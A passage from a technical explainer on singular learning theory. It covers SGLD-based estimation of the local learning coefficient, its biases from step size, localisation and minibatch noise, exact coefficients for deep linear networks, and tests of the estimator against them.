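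The formula also assumes that w* minimises the population loss, which nobody can observe. Experimenters use the trained weights instead, so they find the weights and measure the loss around them with the same data. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in networks whose coefficients they knew. In a regular model with a negligible Gaussian term, it even improves the estimate. The weights with the lowest training loss give exactly d/2, the correct coefficient, while the true parameter gives 1 − β times that on average, which is about 7% too low at a million examples.

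### Sampling with noisy gradients

Most of the cost lies in drawing samples from the local posterior. Classical samplers need the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011 and which needs only a minibatch. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2) · [−nβ·∇L_m(w) + γ·(w* − w)] + random noise

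where L_m is the average loss on a minibatch of m examples, ε is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε in every coordinate. The gradient term moves the weights downhill as in ordinary training, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise pushes them in random directions. With exact gradients and very small steps, a long chain visits each region as often as the local posterior requires. Minibatch gradients make this only approximately true, but a sample then costs about as much as one training step.

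The whole procedure is as follows.

1. Load the trained weights w* and compute their loss L_n(w*) on the dataset.
2. Choose nβ, γ, the step size ε, the batch size m and the number of steps.
3. Draw a minibatch and record its loss at the current weights.
4. Compute the gradient of that same loss and update the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the chain is complete.
6. Plot the recorded losses and discard those from before the curve levels off. This initial stretch is the burn-in.
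7. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

Updating only one component's weights, or computing the loss on a chosen dataset, gives an estimate of a refined LLC.

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain hasn't spread out by the end of the run and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the loss overflow. To choose it they borrow a check from a slower sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which accepts or rejects each proposed step with a probability that corrects for the finite step size. They compute this probability for perhaps one step in twenty, without ever rejecting a step, and aim for an average between 0.90 and 0.95. A lower average means that the steps are too large, and a higher one means that the chain could move faster. (Their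 written guide gives these two adjustments the wrong way round, contrary to its own warning that large steps cause numerical errors.)

Larger networks usually need smaller steps and therefore longer chains. Lau and colleagues used ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps for linear networks with about a thousand parameters, and ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps for those with about 100 million. In both cases they set γ to 1 and kept only the last tenth of the chain. They advise extending a chain until the loss curve is flat, because even a slight upward slope can mean that the estimate is far too low. Running a chain longer than necessary takes more time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

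The chain can escape to a different region with lower loss if γ is too small, but too large a γ makes the pull towards w* overwhelm the gradient of the loss, so the samples carry little information about the landscape. When a run escapes or overflows, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 while reducing the step size and lengthening the chain.

The ResNet18 experiments relied on comparisons because there were no true values to calibrate against. The sampler's settings were chosen once for each set of experiments and used at every checkpoint of every training run in the set. A few chains diverged or gave negative estimates under these settings and were removed by hand.

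### What a finite estimate counts

A quadratic loss shows what the settings do, because the local posterior is then Gaussian and no sampling is necessary. Suppose that the loss above its minimum is ½·Σ μw², with one curvature μ for each direction. The spread of the samples in a direction has variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the average excess loss is ½·Σ μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives

λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

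In an example with four directions of curvature 10, 1, 0.01 and 0, the first three are quadratic and the last is completely flat, so the true coefficient is 1.5. With nβ = 100, the estimate is 1.24 at γ = 1 and 1.00 at γ = 10. The formula depends only on the ratio nβ/γ, and the table gives each direction's contribution at several values of this ratio.

| nβ/γ | μ = 10 | μ = 1 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0 | Estimate |
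|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0 | 1.49 |

A direction contributes almost 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if its curvature is well below. The estimate is therefore a soft count of constrained directions, and the settings determine how much curvature a direction needs to count as constrained. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) derives the same formula for a single component of a network and identifies it as half the effective number of well-determined parameters, a quantity that David MacKay used in 1992.

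Keeping the settings fixed makes estimates comparable, but an estimate can still change when λ doesn't. Suppose training makes all four curvatures ten times larger. The true coefficient is still 1.5, but the estimate at nβ = 100 and γ = 1 rises from 1.24 to 1.45, because the direction with curvature 0.01 now has curvature 0.1 and counts almost fully. A rising estimate can therefore mean that the network depends on more directions, or only that the loss has become steeper in directions it already depended on.

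When γ is much larger than nβμ in every direction, the estimate is approximately ½·(nβ/γ) times the sum of the curvatures. This is nβ times the average rise in loss after adding Gaussian noise of fixed size to the weights, rather than a count. Lau and colleagues note that this average is a standard measure of flatness in earlier work on generalization. Their estimator differs in that its samples spread further in directions where the loss rises slowly.

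The formula assumes that the chain has run long enough to spread. In a direction with curvature μ, this takes about 1/(ε·(nβμ + γ)) steps. The main ResNet18 runs used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and chains of at most 3,000 steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nβ is about 4,600. If the loss were quadratic, the chain would need roughly 1,100 steps to spread in a direction with curvature 1, about 106,000 in one with curvature 0.01, and five million in a flat one.

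After 3,000 steps the samples in a flat direction have spread by only about 0.02, although γ = 1 would eventually allow a spread of 1. In runs like these, the samples stay near the trained weights mainly because the chain is short, and directions with low curvature contribute very little to the estimate. A slow upward slope in the loss curve is therefore a warning sign, because the samples may still be spreading in many of these directions. Samples don't always stay so close to the trained weights. Ji and colleagues report that standard settings move each weight of a billion-parameter language model by several times its own size.

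When the minimum isn't quadratic, the estimate can approach the true value extremely slowly. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the exact average for the loss a²b², whose coefficient at the origin is 1/2 and whose multiplicity is 2. For large nβ the estimate is close to

½ − 1 / (log(16·nβ/γ²) − 0.577)

At nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1/4, this is 0.43. Reaching 0.49 with the same γ would require an nβ of about 2 × 10⁴¹. The gap comes from the logarithmic correction in the volume law, which shrinks very slowly as the dataset grows.

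### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The true coefficient is positive, but an estimate can be negative. Suppose a checkpoint's loss is δ above the bottom of its valley, and γ is small enough for the samples to settle around the bottom. Their average loss is then λ/(nβ) above the bottom. The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from this average and multiplies the difference by nβ, which gives λ − nβδ. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so a gap of 0.001 lowers the estimate by 72. The error is obvious when the estimate is negative, but a positive estimate may also be too low for the same reason.

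Early in training, the checkpoint may lie on a long slope with no minimum nearby. Cai shows that for a linear loss with gradient g, the estimate is −(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.1 therefore gives an estimate of −100, although the loss has no curvature.

Cai measured the effect in five small networks trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The average estimate was −15,513 before training and −3,161 after one epoch. It became positive at epoch 9 and reached 373 at epoch 100.

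A different baseline avoids negative values but introduces other problems. Cai also tried subtracting the lowest loss that the chain visited, or the lowest loss that a chain visited around the final checkpoint. At epoch 40, the estimate was 253 with the checkpoint's own loss as the baseline, 117 with the lowest loss on the chain's path, and 503 with the lowest loss around the final checkpoint. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the estimate rose by 121 with the first baseline but fell by 26 with the second and by 412 with the third, so the choice of baseline determined whether complexity seemed to rise or fall.

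A chain that starts at a true local minimum can also produce a negative estimate if it escapes to a region with lower loss. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, a shorter chain or a larger γ. Each keeps the samples closer to the starting point, but the chain may then explore too little of the landscape.

Language models are seldom at a strict minimum of the population loss, but Chen and Murfet offer an explanation of why estimates of the learning coefficient may still be usable for them. They treat the distribution of text as a linear map from contexts to the probabilities of what comes next. They then use a singular value decomposition to split this map into independent patterns, ordered by strength, which they call modes. In the Pile, a large collection of text, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Another links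 unfinished parentheses to a closing bracket. Weak modes correspond to rare or faint associations, and removing those below a cutoff leaves a simplified "effective" distribution.

Suppose the network has learned the strong modes and can't make progress on the weak ones, perhaps because it has no capacity left to memorize rare word pairs. The weak modes then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Chen and Murfet compare two SGLD chains with identical noise, one following the loss on real text and the other the loss on the effective distribution. They prove that, under certain conditions, the distance between the chains is bounded by a multiple of the largest difference between the gradients. An estimate from real text would then describe the landscape of the effective distribution, and the trained weights may be close to a minimum of that landscape even though the loss on real text could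 still be lower.

This interpretation fits the quadratic example, where the settings determine how weak a curvature the estimate can detect. Chen and Murfet describe β as a resolution dial, with higher values revealing finer structure in the data.

However, the theorem's conditions are much stricter than common practice. The theorem requires γ to be larger than nβM, where M bounds how fast the gradient can change, so it is at least the steepest curvature. In the quadratic example M is at least 10, so at nβ = 100 the theorem requires γ above 1,000. The estimate would then be below 0.30, although the true value is 1.5. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the loss gradient also draws the two chains together in a bowl-shaped valley. The proof doesn't use this effect. It also needs large minibatches, which Chen and Murfet acknowledge as a weakness.

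Even if the chains stay close, small discrepancies in the losses matter because the estimate multiplies the difference between two losses by nβ. At nβ = 1,000, a discrepancy of 0.001 in each loss could change the estimate by 2. Chen and Murfet therefore also assume that the average log probability is almost the same under both distributions. In their rough calculation for a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, this assumption looks mild once the context is longer than about 33 tokens.

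This account is plausible for a trained language model whose remaining errors involve rare patterns, but it doesn't apply to an early checkpoint, where the slope comes from common patterns the network is about to learn.

### Using the variance of the loss

The need for a baseline disappears if one measures how much the sampled losses vary instead of how high they are on average. The gamma distribution of excess losses has variance λ/(nβ)², which suggests the estimator

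λ̂_V = (nβ)² · (variance of L_n(w) over the local posterior)

Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged, so the loss at the minimum does not affect the estimate. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 for the ordinary posterior. According to Cai, Imai proved that it converges to λ when β is a constant divided by log n and the usual assumptions of the theory hold. Physicists obtain a material's heat capacity from fluctuations in its energy in the same way, and Lau and colleagues note that one can regard the learning coefficient as a heat capacity.

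The variance also depends on nβ and γ. For a quadratic loss, each direction contributes half the square of nβμ/(nβμ + γ), so directions with low curvature contribute even less. In the example with four directions and nβ = 100, the variance is 1.11 at γ = 1 and 0.91 at γ = 10.

A slope also distorts the estimate based on the variance. For a loss that falls in a straight line, Cai shows that this estimate is (nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ, which has the same size as the error in the estimate based on the mean, but the opposite sign. A checkpoint on a steep slope therefore appears complex, and the experimenter cannot detect the problem from a negative estimate.

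Minibatches cause a further difficulty. The loss on a random minibatch varies even if the weights stay still, and this variation adds to the variance that the estimator is supposed to measure. The factor (nβ)² then magnifies it. Cai's correction, the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), measures the minibatch noise separately. At each of M sampled weight settings, it evaluates the loss on N independent minibatches and averages the results. The estimate is

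SIVE = (nβ)² · [S² − (1/M)·Σ s_j²/N]

where S² is the variance of the M averages, and s_j² is the variance among the N minibatches at setting j. Averaging N minibatches leaves noise with variance of about s_j²/N in each average, and the formula subtracts exactly this amount.

Cai proves that SIVE is an unbiased estimator of the variance along the same path without minibatch noise, provided that the evaluation minibatches are independent of those that drive the chain. The correction doesn't fix errors in the path itself, such as those from large steps or short chains. It also requires N additional evaluations at every setting the experimenter keeps.

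Cai first tested SIVE on the losses u² and u²v², adding artificial noise to each evaluation. With nβ = 10,000, noise of standard deviation 0.002 and N = 64, the noise alone should add 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the variance estimate. For u², where λ = 1/2, the uncorrected estimate was 6.83 and SIVE gave 0.58, close to the 0.55 that Cai calculated for the finite step size. For u²v², the uncorrected estimate was 6.68 and SIVE gave 0.43, compared with 0.42 for exact sampling. An estimate based on the mean, with the lowest noisy loss as its baseline, gave about 11 in both cases, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is well below the true minimum.

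For the MNIST networks, Cai used N = 512 minibatches of 64 images. The table shows averages over the five networks, with the estimate based on the mean and the checkpoint's own loss for comparison.

| Epoch | Uncorrected variance estimate | Share due to minibatch noise | SIVE | Estimate based on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 | −3,161 |
| 40 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 | 253 |
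| 100 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 | 373 |

From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the uncorrected estimate fell and SIVE rose in every network. SIVE reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, and by epoch 100 it had risen by 28% to 39%. The uncorrected estimate did not show this rise because the minibatch noise shrank by more than the corrected variance grew.

Cai repeated the measurement with the Gaussian term half, twice and four times as wide. Across five networks and four widths, including the original, SIVE showed the early drop and the later rise in 19 of the 20 combinations. But the values at epoch 40 ranged from 65 with the narrowest Gaussian to 840 with the widest, so none of them is a reliable estimate of the network's actual LLC.

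To test whether the slope caused the late rise, Cai subtracted from each sampled loss the part that the gradient at the checkpoint predicts. The late rise then appeared in only 3 of the 20 combinations. This doesn't prove that the slope caused it, because the predicted part and the remainder were too strongly correlated to separate cleanly. Cai therefore presents SIVE as a diagnostic for a stated width of the Gaussian term, not as an estimate of λ. All the MNIST results come from one network design. The late rise is reproducible within that design, but it could reflect a growing number of constrained directions, a change in the slope, or both.

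## Calculated coefficients and tests of the estimator against them

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) lists the families of models for which mathematicians have calculated λ exactly, with a separate calculation for each family. The families include mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks, factor analysis, some networks with one hidden layer, and deep linear networks.

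Existing algebra is of limited help with these calculations. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, explains that algebraic geometers have mostly studied the corresponding threshold over the complex numbers. The complex threshold never exceeds one, whereas over the real numbers a sum of ten squares has λ = 5. The best parameters of a learning model also tend to form curves and surfaces, which are harder to analyse than an isolated point.

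### One linear map in several architectures

A linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no activation functions between them. With two matrices, it computes y = W₂W₁x. It can represent only linear maps, and its parameters are redundant because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between W₂ and W₁ leaves the product unchanged. The smallest case is the model y = abx.

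Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for two-layer linear networks of every size in 2005. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) recalculates some of the values by another method and agrees with them. Let r be the rank of the true map, which is the number of independent directions in its output. Subtract r from the number of inputs, hidden units and outputs, and call the results p, q and s. If none of these exceeds the sum of the other two, then

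λ = ½·r·(inputs + outputs − r) + ⅛·[2(pq + ps + qs) − p² − q² − s²]

with an extra 1/8 if p + q + s is odd. If one of them does exceed the sum of the other two, the second term is half the product of the two smaller ones. For y = abx with a true product of 0, r is 0 and p, q and s are all 1, so λ = 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, which agrees with the area calculation for a²b².

The first term comes from the true map. Matrices of rank r form a surface with r·(inputs + outputs − r) dimensions, and each dimension adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient. The second term comes from the spare capacity, which has to contribute nothing to the output.

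For a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10 hidden units, and a true map of rank 10, q is 0 and the second term vanishes, so λ = ½ × 10 × 190 = 950. This is 50 less than half the number of weights, which is 2,000 in total. The difference is half the 100 entries of an invertible 10 × 10 matrix that one can insert, with its inverse, between the two weight matrices without changing the map. With 100 hidden units, p, q and s are all 90. The second term is then ⅛ × 3 × 8,100 = 3,037.5, so λ = 3,987.5, compared with 10,000 for half the number of weights.

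In 2024 Aoyagi extended the result to any number of layers. The calculation again subtracts r from every width, including those of the input and output. It then selects the layers with the smallest remainders, and the wider layers have no effect on λ. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) points out that the result assumes a linear true function that the network can represent exactly. Aoyagi also shows that biases add only half the number of outputs to λ, or 50 in this example, because together they only shift the output by a constant.

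The table gives λ for the same map of rank 10 in networks without biases.

| Network | Half the number of weights | λ |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix, no hidden layer | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Two matrices, hidden width 10 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Two matrices, hidden width 50 | 5,000 | 2,550 |
| Two matrices, hidden width 100 | 10,000 | 3,987.5 |
| Two matrices, hidden width 1,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Ten matrices, all widths 100 | 50,000 | 3,177.5 |
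| Ninety matrices, all widths 100 | 450,000 | 2,997.5 |

Widening the hidden layer raises λ until the width reaches 190, after which λ stays at 5,000. Adding layers of width 100 lowers λ, even though each layer adds 10,000 weights and the network can still represent the same maps. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* shows the same decline with depth in randomly chosen linear networks of 2 to 800 hidden layers.

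The learning coefficient λ therefore depends on the architecture as well as the function. At a million examples, the leading penalty λ·log n is about 13,100 at hidden width 10 and 55,100 at hidden width 100, although both networks compute the same function.

### Upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on the LLC for networks with one hidden layer. The activation function must be analytic and equal to zero at zero, as tanh and the swish function x/(1 + e^(−x)) are. The bound applies at certain points where some hidden units reproduce the true function and the spare units contribute nothing.

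The calculation of the upper bound starts by expanding the output of the spare units in powers of the inputs. The loss can be small only if all the resulting coefficients are small. Kurumadani compares the calculation to shopping on a budget. Each coefficient is an item priced at the power of the input it multiplies, and the budget is the number of weights leading into the spare units. The buyer takes the cheapest items first, may buy a fraction of the last one, and buys at most as many items as there are weights leading out of the spare units. The upper bound is half the number of items bought plus half the number of weights attached to the other units.

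The network with 128 tanh units that learns to output zero has one input and one output, and all its units are spare. Because tanh has only odd powers, we find the bound by adding the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on until the total reaches 128, then halving the number of terms used. The first eleven terms add up to 121, and the remaining 7 is 7/23 of the twelfth. That makes 11.30 terms and a bound of 5.65, which agrees with the earlier volume calculation. For tanh networks with one input, the bound equals an exact value that Aoyagi found in 2009, so 5.65 is the exact LLC at the point where all weights are zero.

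With more inputs the bound can be loose. For a network with a linear activation function, d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs, when the true map is zero, the bound is d²/2, while the exact value is 3d²/8 for even d. At d = 100 these are 5,000 and 3,750. They differ because the proof covers only some of the coordinate patches, and the others can contain a smaller value.

The result doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't analytic, or networks with more than one hidden layer. For nonlinear polynomial activation functions, it covers only the case in which every hidden unit is spare. Aoyagi treats ReLU networks with one hidden layer separately, by dividing the inputs into regions where the same units are active, so that the network is linear in each region. As a check on sampling, an upper bound can only expose estimates that are too high, but short chains and nearly flat directions make estimates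 too low.

### An exact algorithm for two parameters

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the LLC at the origin for any polynomial loss in two variables with rational coefficients. It plots each term aⁱbʲ as a point (i, j) and uses the Newton polygon, which is the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. The diagonal from (0, 0) enters this region at some point (δ, δ), and in suitable coordinates the LLC is λ = 1/δ. For a² + b², the diagonal enters at (1, 1), so λ = 1. For a²b⁴, it enters at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4.

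The choice of coordinates matters. The diagram of (a − b)² also gives δ = 1, but the loss is constant along the line a = b and λ is 1/2. Replacing b with b + a turns the loss into b², and the diagonal then enters the diagram at (2, 2), which gives the correct λ. Earlier methods could require infinitely many such substitutions. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that a finite number is enough and calculate a limit on that number from the degree of the polynomial.

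They applied the algorithm to small networks that square their activations and use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer, with entries that depend on two parameters. They then ran SGLD on the same networks, with five chains of 10,000 steps.

| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
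| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

All the estimates are too low, probably because the chains stay too close to their starting points. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, a chain of 10,000 steps moves only about 0.3 in a flat direction, and the loss around the most degenerate minima hardly rises within that distance. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues caution that they used one fixed choice of settings. Longer chains or larger steps might reduce the error.

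The method handles only two parameters, which is very few for a neural network, and the loss must be equivalent to a polynomial for calculating λ. Networks with other activation functions may need new techniques to meet the polynomial requirement. Even within these limits the method can be slow, and the calculation for five layers with cubed activations didn't finish within an hour. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest using it on larger models with all but two weights frozen, where it could check a refined LLC.

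### Calibration on deep linear networks

Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks made it possible to test the estimator on large models. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size groups, ranging from about a thousand to about 100 million parameters. Networks in the smallest group had 2 to 5 layers of width 5 to 50, and those in the largest had 2 to 40 layers of width 500 to 3,000. The largest group had 54 networks, and the others had 93 to 100 each. The weights were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and each matrix had a 50% chance of being replaced by one of random rank, so that the true maps differed in complexity.

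Each network's own outputs supplied the labels for its training set of 100,000 or a million random inputs, so its weights were a global minimum. The sampler started from these weights, with settings chosen once for each group. On a logarithmic plot, the estimates follow the exact values closely across all six groups. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* plots the relative error for each group but gives no average. Some runs failed because the chain's loss overflowed. In a second experiment, ordinary training first brought the networks to a minimum, and the estimates remained accurate.

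The comparison has a weakness that better sampling wouldn't remove. The formula gives the learning coefficient of the whole model, which is the smallest LLC among the global minima, whereas the sampler measures the LLC at one of them. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* predicts that the two will be close but doesn't prove it, and they can differ substantially. In the example with 100 hidden units and a true map of rank 10, if W₁ is invertible and W₂ has rank 10, changes to W₂ alone can alter every entry of the product independently, so the LLC at this point is 10,000/2 = 5,000. A perfect estimate of it would appear to be about 25% too high when compared with the model's coefficient of 3,987.5.

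The test conditions also favoured the estimator. The inputs ranged from −10 to 10, which makes the loss steep, and the large datasets made weak curvature detectable. With γ = 1 and a million examples, a direction contributes half its full value to the estimate when its curvature is only 0.000014. A shallow network of this kind probably has few constrained directions flatter than that.

A related experiment shows that an estimate can change when the exact coefficient does not. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* follows linear networks with five inputs and five outputs as they train from very small weights. Such networks learn the true map one direction at a time, so the rank of their own map rises in steps. At each checkpoint, the sampler used the network's own outputs as labels, which made the current weights a global minimum. The estimates rose when the loss fell. Yet if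 all the hidden layers are wider than 10, Aoyagi's formula gives 25/2 = 12.5 for every rank from 0 to 5. In networks of that width, the rise must come from directions in weight space becoming steep enough to affect the estimate, which is still a real change in the network.

### Which sampler works best

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) designed a benchmark that avoids the confusion between local and global coefficients. The benchmark also uses deep linear networks, but generates parameters with different known LLCs within the same network. A sampler does well if it recovers these values.

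There is little theory to predict which sampler will succeed. The usual proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the minimum. In a linear network with N matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient grows faster than this when there are two or more matrices. For example, the loss w⁴ has gradient 4w³, and one step without noise moves the weight from w to w − 2ε·nβ·w³. If ε·nβ is 0.01, any weight beyond 10 overshoots to a point farther from the minimum on the other side, and the next step overshoots by even more. Noise would eventually carry an infinitely long chain into this region, but a finite chain that starts near the minimum may never get there. This is one reason to ask only for good local samples.

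Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which takes smaller steps for weights with large recent gradients and larger steps for weights with small ones, and scales the noise to match. Plain SGLD needs a step size small enough for the steepest direction, which can make it very slow to spread in the flatter ones. Individual step sizes reduce this problem when the steep and flat directions belong to different weights. The samplers recovered useful local information in these networks, but Hitchcock and Hoogland stress that no existing theory explains why.

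### How estimates grow with the size of the problem

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether estimates grow with problem difficulty at the rate theory predicts. One test used two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden width r between 1 and 100. The true map had the same form, so theory gives λ = −0.5r² + 100r. He trained ten networks at each of twenty widths and estimated their LLCs with chains of 2,000 steps. The best quadratic fit to the estimates was −0.429r² + 87.3r.

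The fit has the right shape, but the estimates are too low. These terms of the fit give 830 at r = 10, where the exact value is 950, and 4,444 at r = 100, where the exact value is 5,000. The shortfall is between 11% and 13% at every width, which suggests a consistent undercount. The training sets had only 500 examples, far fewer than in the calibration by Lau and colleagues.

The second test used polynomials with adjustable coefficients, f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + a_d·x^d, with degrees up to about 1,000. These models are regular, so λ is half the number of coefficients, (d + 1)/2. To avoid numerical problems, Lakkapragada restricted the inputs to an interval, trying [−1, 1], [−0.75, 0.75] and [−0.5, 0.5]. Every estimate was below the theoretical value, and narrower intervals gave lower estimates. He suggests that restricting the inputs makes the model singular, because two different polynomials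 could agree everywhere on the interval.

This explanation can't be right. If two polynomials agree on an interval, their difference has infinitely many zeros, so it must be the zero polynomial and the two must have identical coefficients. The model therefore stays regular on any interval, however short, and its exact λ is the same on all three.

Nearly flat directions are a better explanation. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature along the coefficient of xⁱ is the average of x²ⁱ. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, this is about 0.08 for x and 0.00000005 for x¹⁰. Changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ does affect the predictions, but far too little to noticeably change the estimate. With 500 examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, a direction contributes half its full value to the estimate when its curvature is 0.012.

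The formula for quadratic losses, ½·Σ nβμ/(nβμ + γ), makes this more precise. Applying it to each coefficient separately gives an upper limit on the estimate, because correlations between the powers of x can only lower the total. The limit is about 1.3 on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, whatever the degree, and about 2.3 on the interval from −0.75 to 0.75, while the exact value at degree 100 is 50.5. On this account, the estimates should fall far below the exact value and be lower on narrower intervals, as Lakkapragada found.

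Larger datasets could also distinguish the two explanations. If the interval made the model singular, more data wouldn't bring the estimates up to (d + 1)/2, but if the directions are only nearly flat, the estimates should rise very slowly with n. On the narrowest interval, each additional power of x lowers the curvature by a factor of more than four, so detecting that curvature takes more than four times as much effective data.

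The small training set also makes the quadratic formula underestimate λ at the highest degrees. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has 1,001 coefficients, but 500 examples can constrain at most 500 combinations of them. The training loss is exactly flat in the other directions, so the formula can give at most 250, although λ is 500.5. The population loss is not flat in those directions.

### Networks without a known coefficient

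For most nonlinear networks, researchers can check only whether estimates are consistent with each other. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* uses a small ReLU network with two hidden layers to compare SGLD with the slower Metropolis-adjusted sampler, which uses the whole dataset at each step. The two gave almost the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is evidence that minibatch gradients add little error to the estimates in such a network. But both samplers used the same estimator and inverse temperature, so they would undercount nearly flat directions in the same way.

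Another test rescaled two neighbouring layers of a ReLU network in opposite directions, which leaves the exact LLC unchanged. The estimates stayed the same as the scaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, but this required setting the step sizes by hand to compensate. In a practical network nobody knows the right compensation in advance, so the sampler would have to learn it.

Lakkapragada trained ReLU autoencoders, which compress their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, on data of increasing rank. The estimates lie almost perfectly on a straight line, but this doesn't prove they are accurate, because there are no exact values to check the slope against.

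No transformer trained on language has a known λ. The calibration on linear networks cannot show how accurate the estimator is for these transformers, because linear networks have neither attention nor nonlinear activation functions, and the data came from a function they could represent exactly. Lau and colleagues could also use the exact values to improve their sampling procedure, which is impossible for a language model. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* concludes that the estimator's accuracy in nonlinear networks will remain an open question until mathematicians can calculate more coefficients.

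Comparing estimates doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the error can depend on how degenerate the network is. In the two-parameter networks that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues tested, the estimates ranked the networks correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. From one layer to five, the exact coefficient fell by a factor of 31 and the estimate by a factor of about 113.

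## Experiments on small networks whose solutions are understood

Free energy describes a Bayesian posterior, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Training might never reach a solution with low free energy if no downhill path leads to it. Researchers can use small networks to test how much this matters, because the possible solutions are partly known in advance and ordinary samplers can explore the posterior.

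### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

The Bayesian view of SGD relies on its noise. Each step uses a minibatch, so its direction is partly random, like that of an SGLD step. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant step size first moves towards a minimum and then bounces around it, and with suitable settings the distribution of the weights in this second phase approximates a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes a closer match when the minibatch noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. SGD then follows the same equation as a Langevin sampler, and at one particular noise level its samples come from the posterior.

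Singular models violate this condition. In the model y = abx, the gradient for a single example is always a multiple of (b, a). The curve of equivalent weights runs in the direction (a, −b), at right angles to the gradient, so minibatch noise doesn't push the weights along it. With small steps, a² − b² stays almost constant throughout training. SGLD adds noise in every direction, so its samples spread along the whole curve. This difference doesn't matter here because every point on the curve gives the same function, but in a larger network the flat directions may lead to other solutions.

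*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes a similar problem with the order of limits. Removing the noise first and then training for an unlimited time may leave the weights in the region where they started. If the noise is reduced only after unlimited training, the weights can reach every region, and the result is the posterior at low noise. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the training of real networks is unlikely to sample from the posterior. Even SGLD would need unrealistically long runs, and SGD also has the wrong distribution over weights at small scales.

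Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, avoided some of these problems by comparing functions instead of weights. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same two-class problem, normally stopping each one as soon as it classified every training example correctly. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set. A function's probability under SGD was the share of trained networks that ended at it. Its Bayesian probability was the chance that a network with random weights computes it, given that the network fits the training set. They calculated this with a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks exactly and wide ones approximately.

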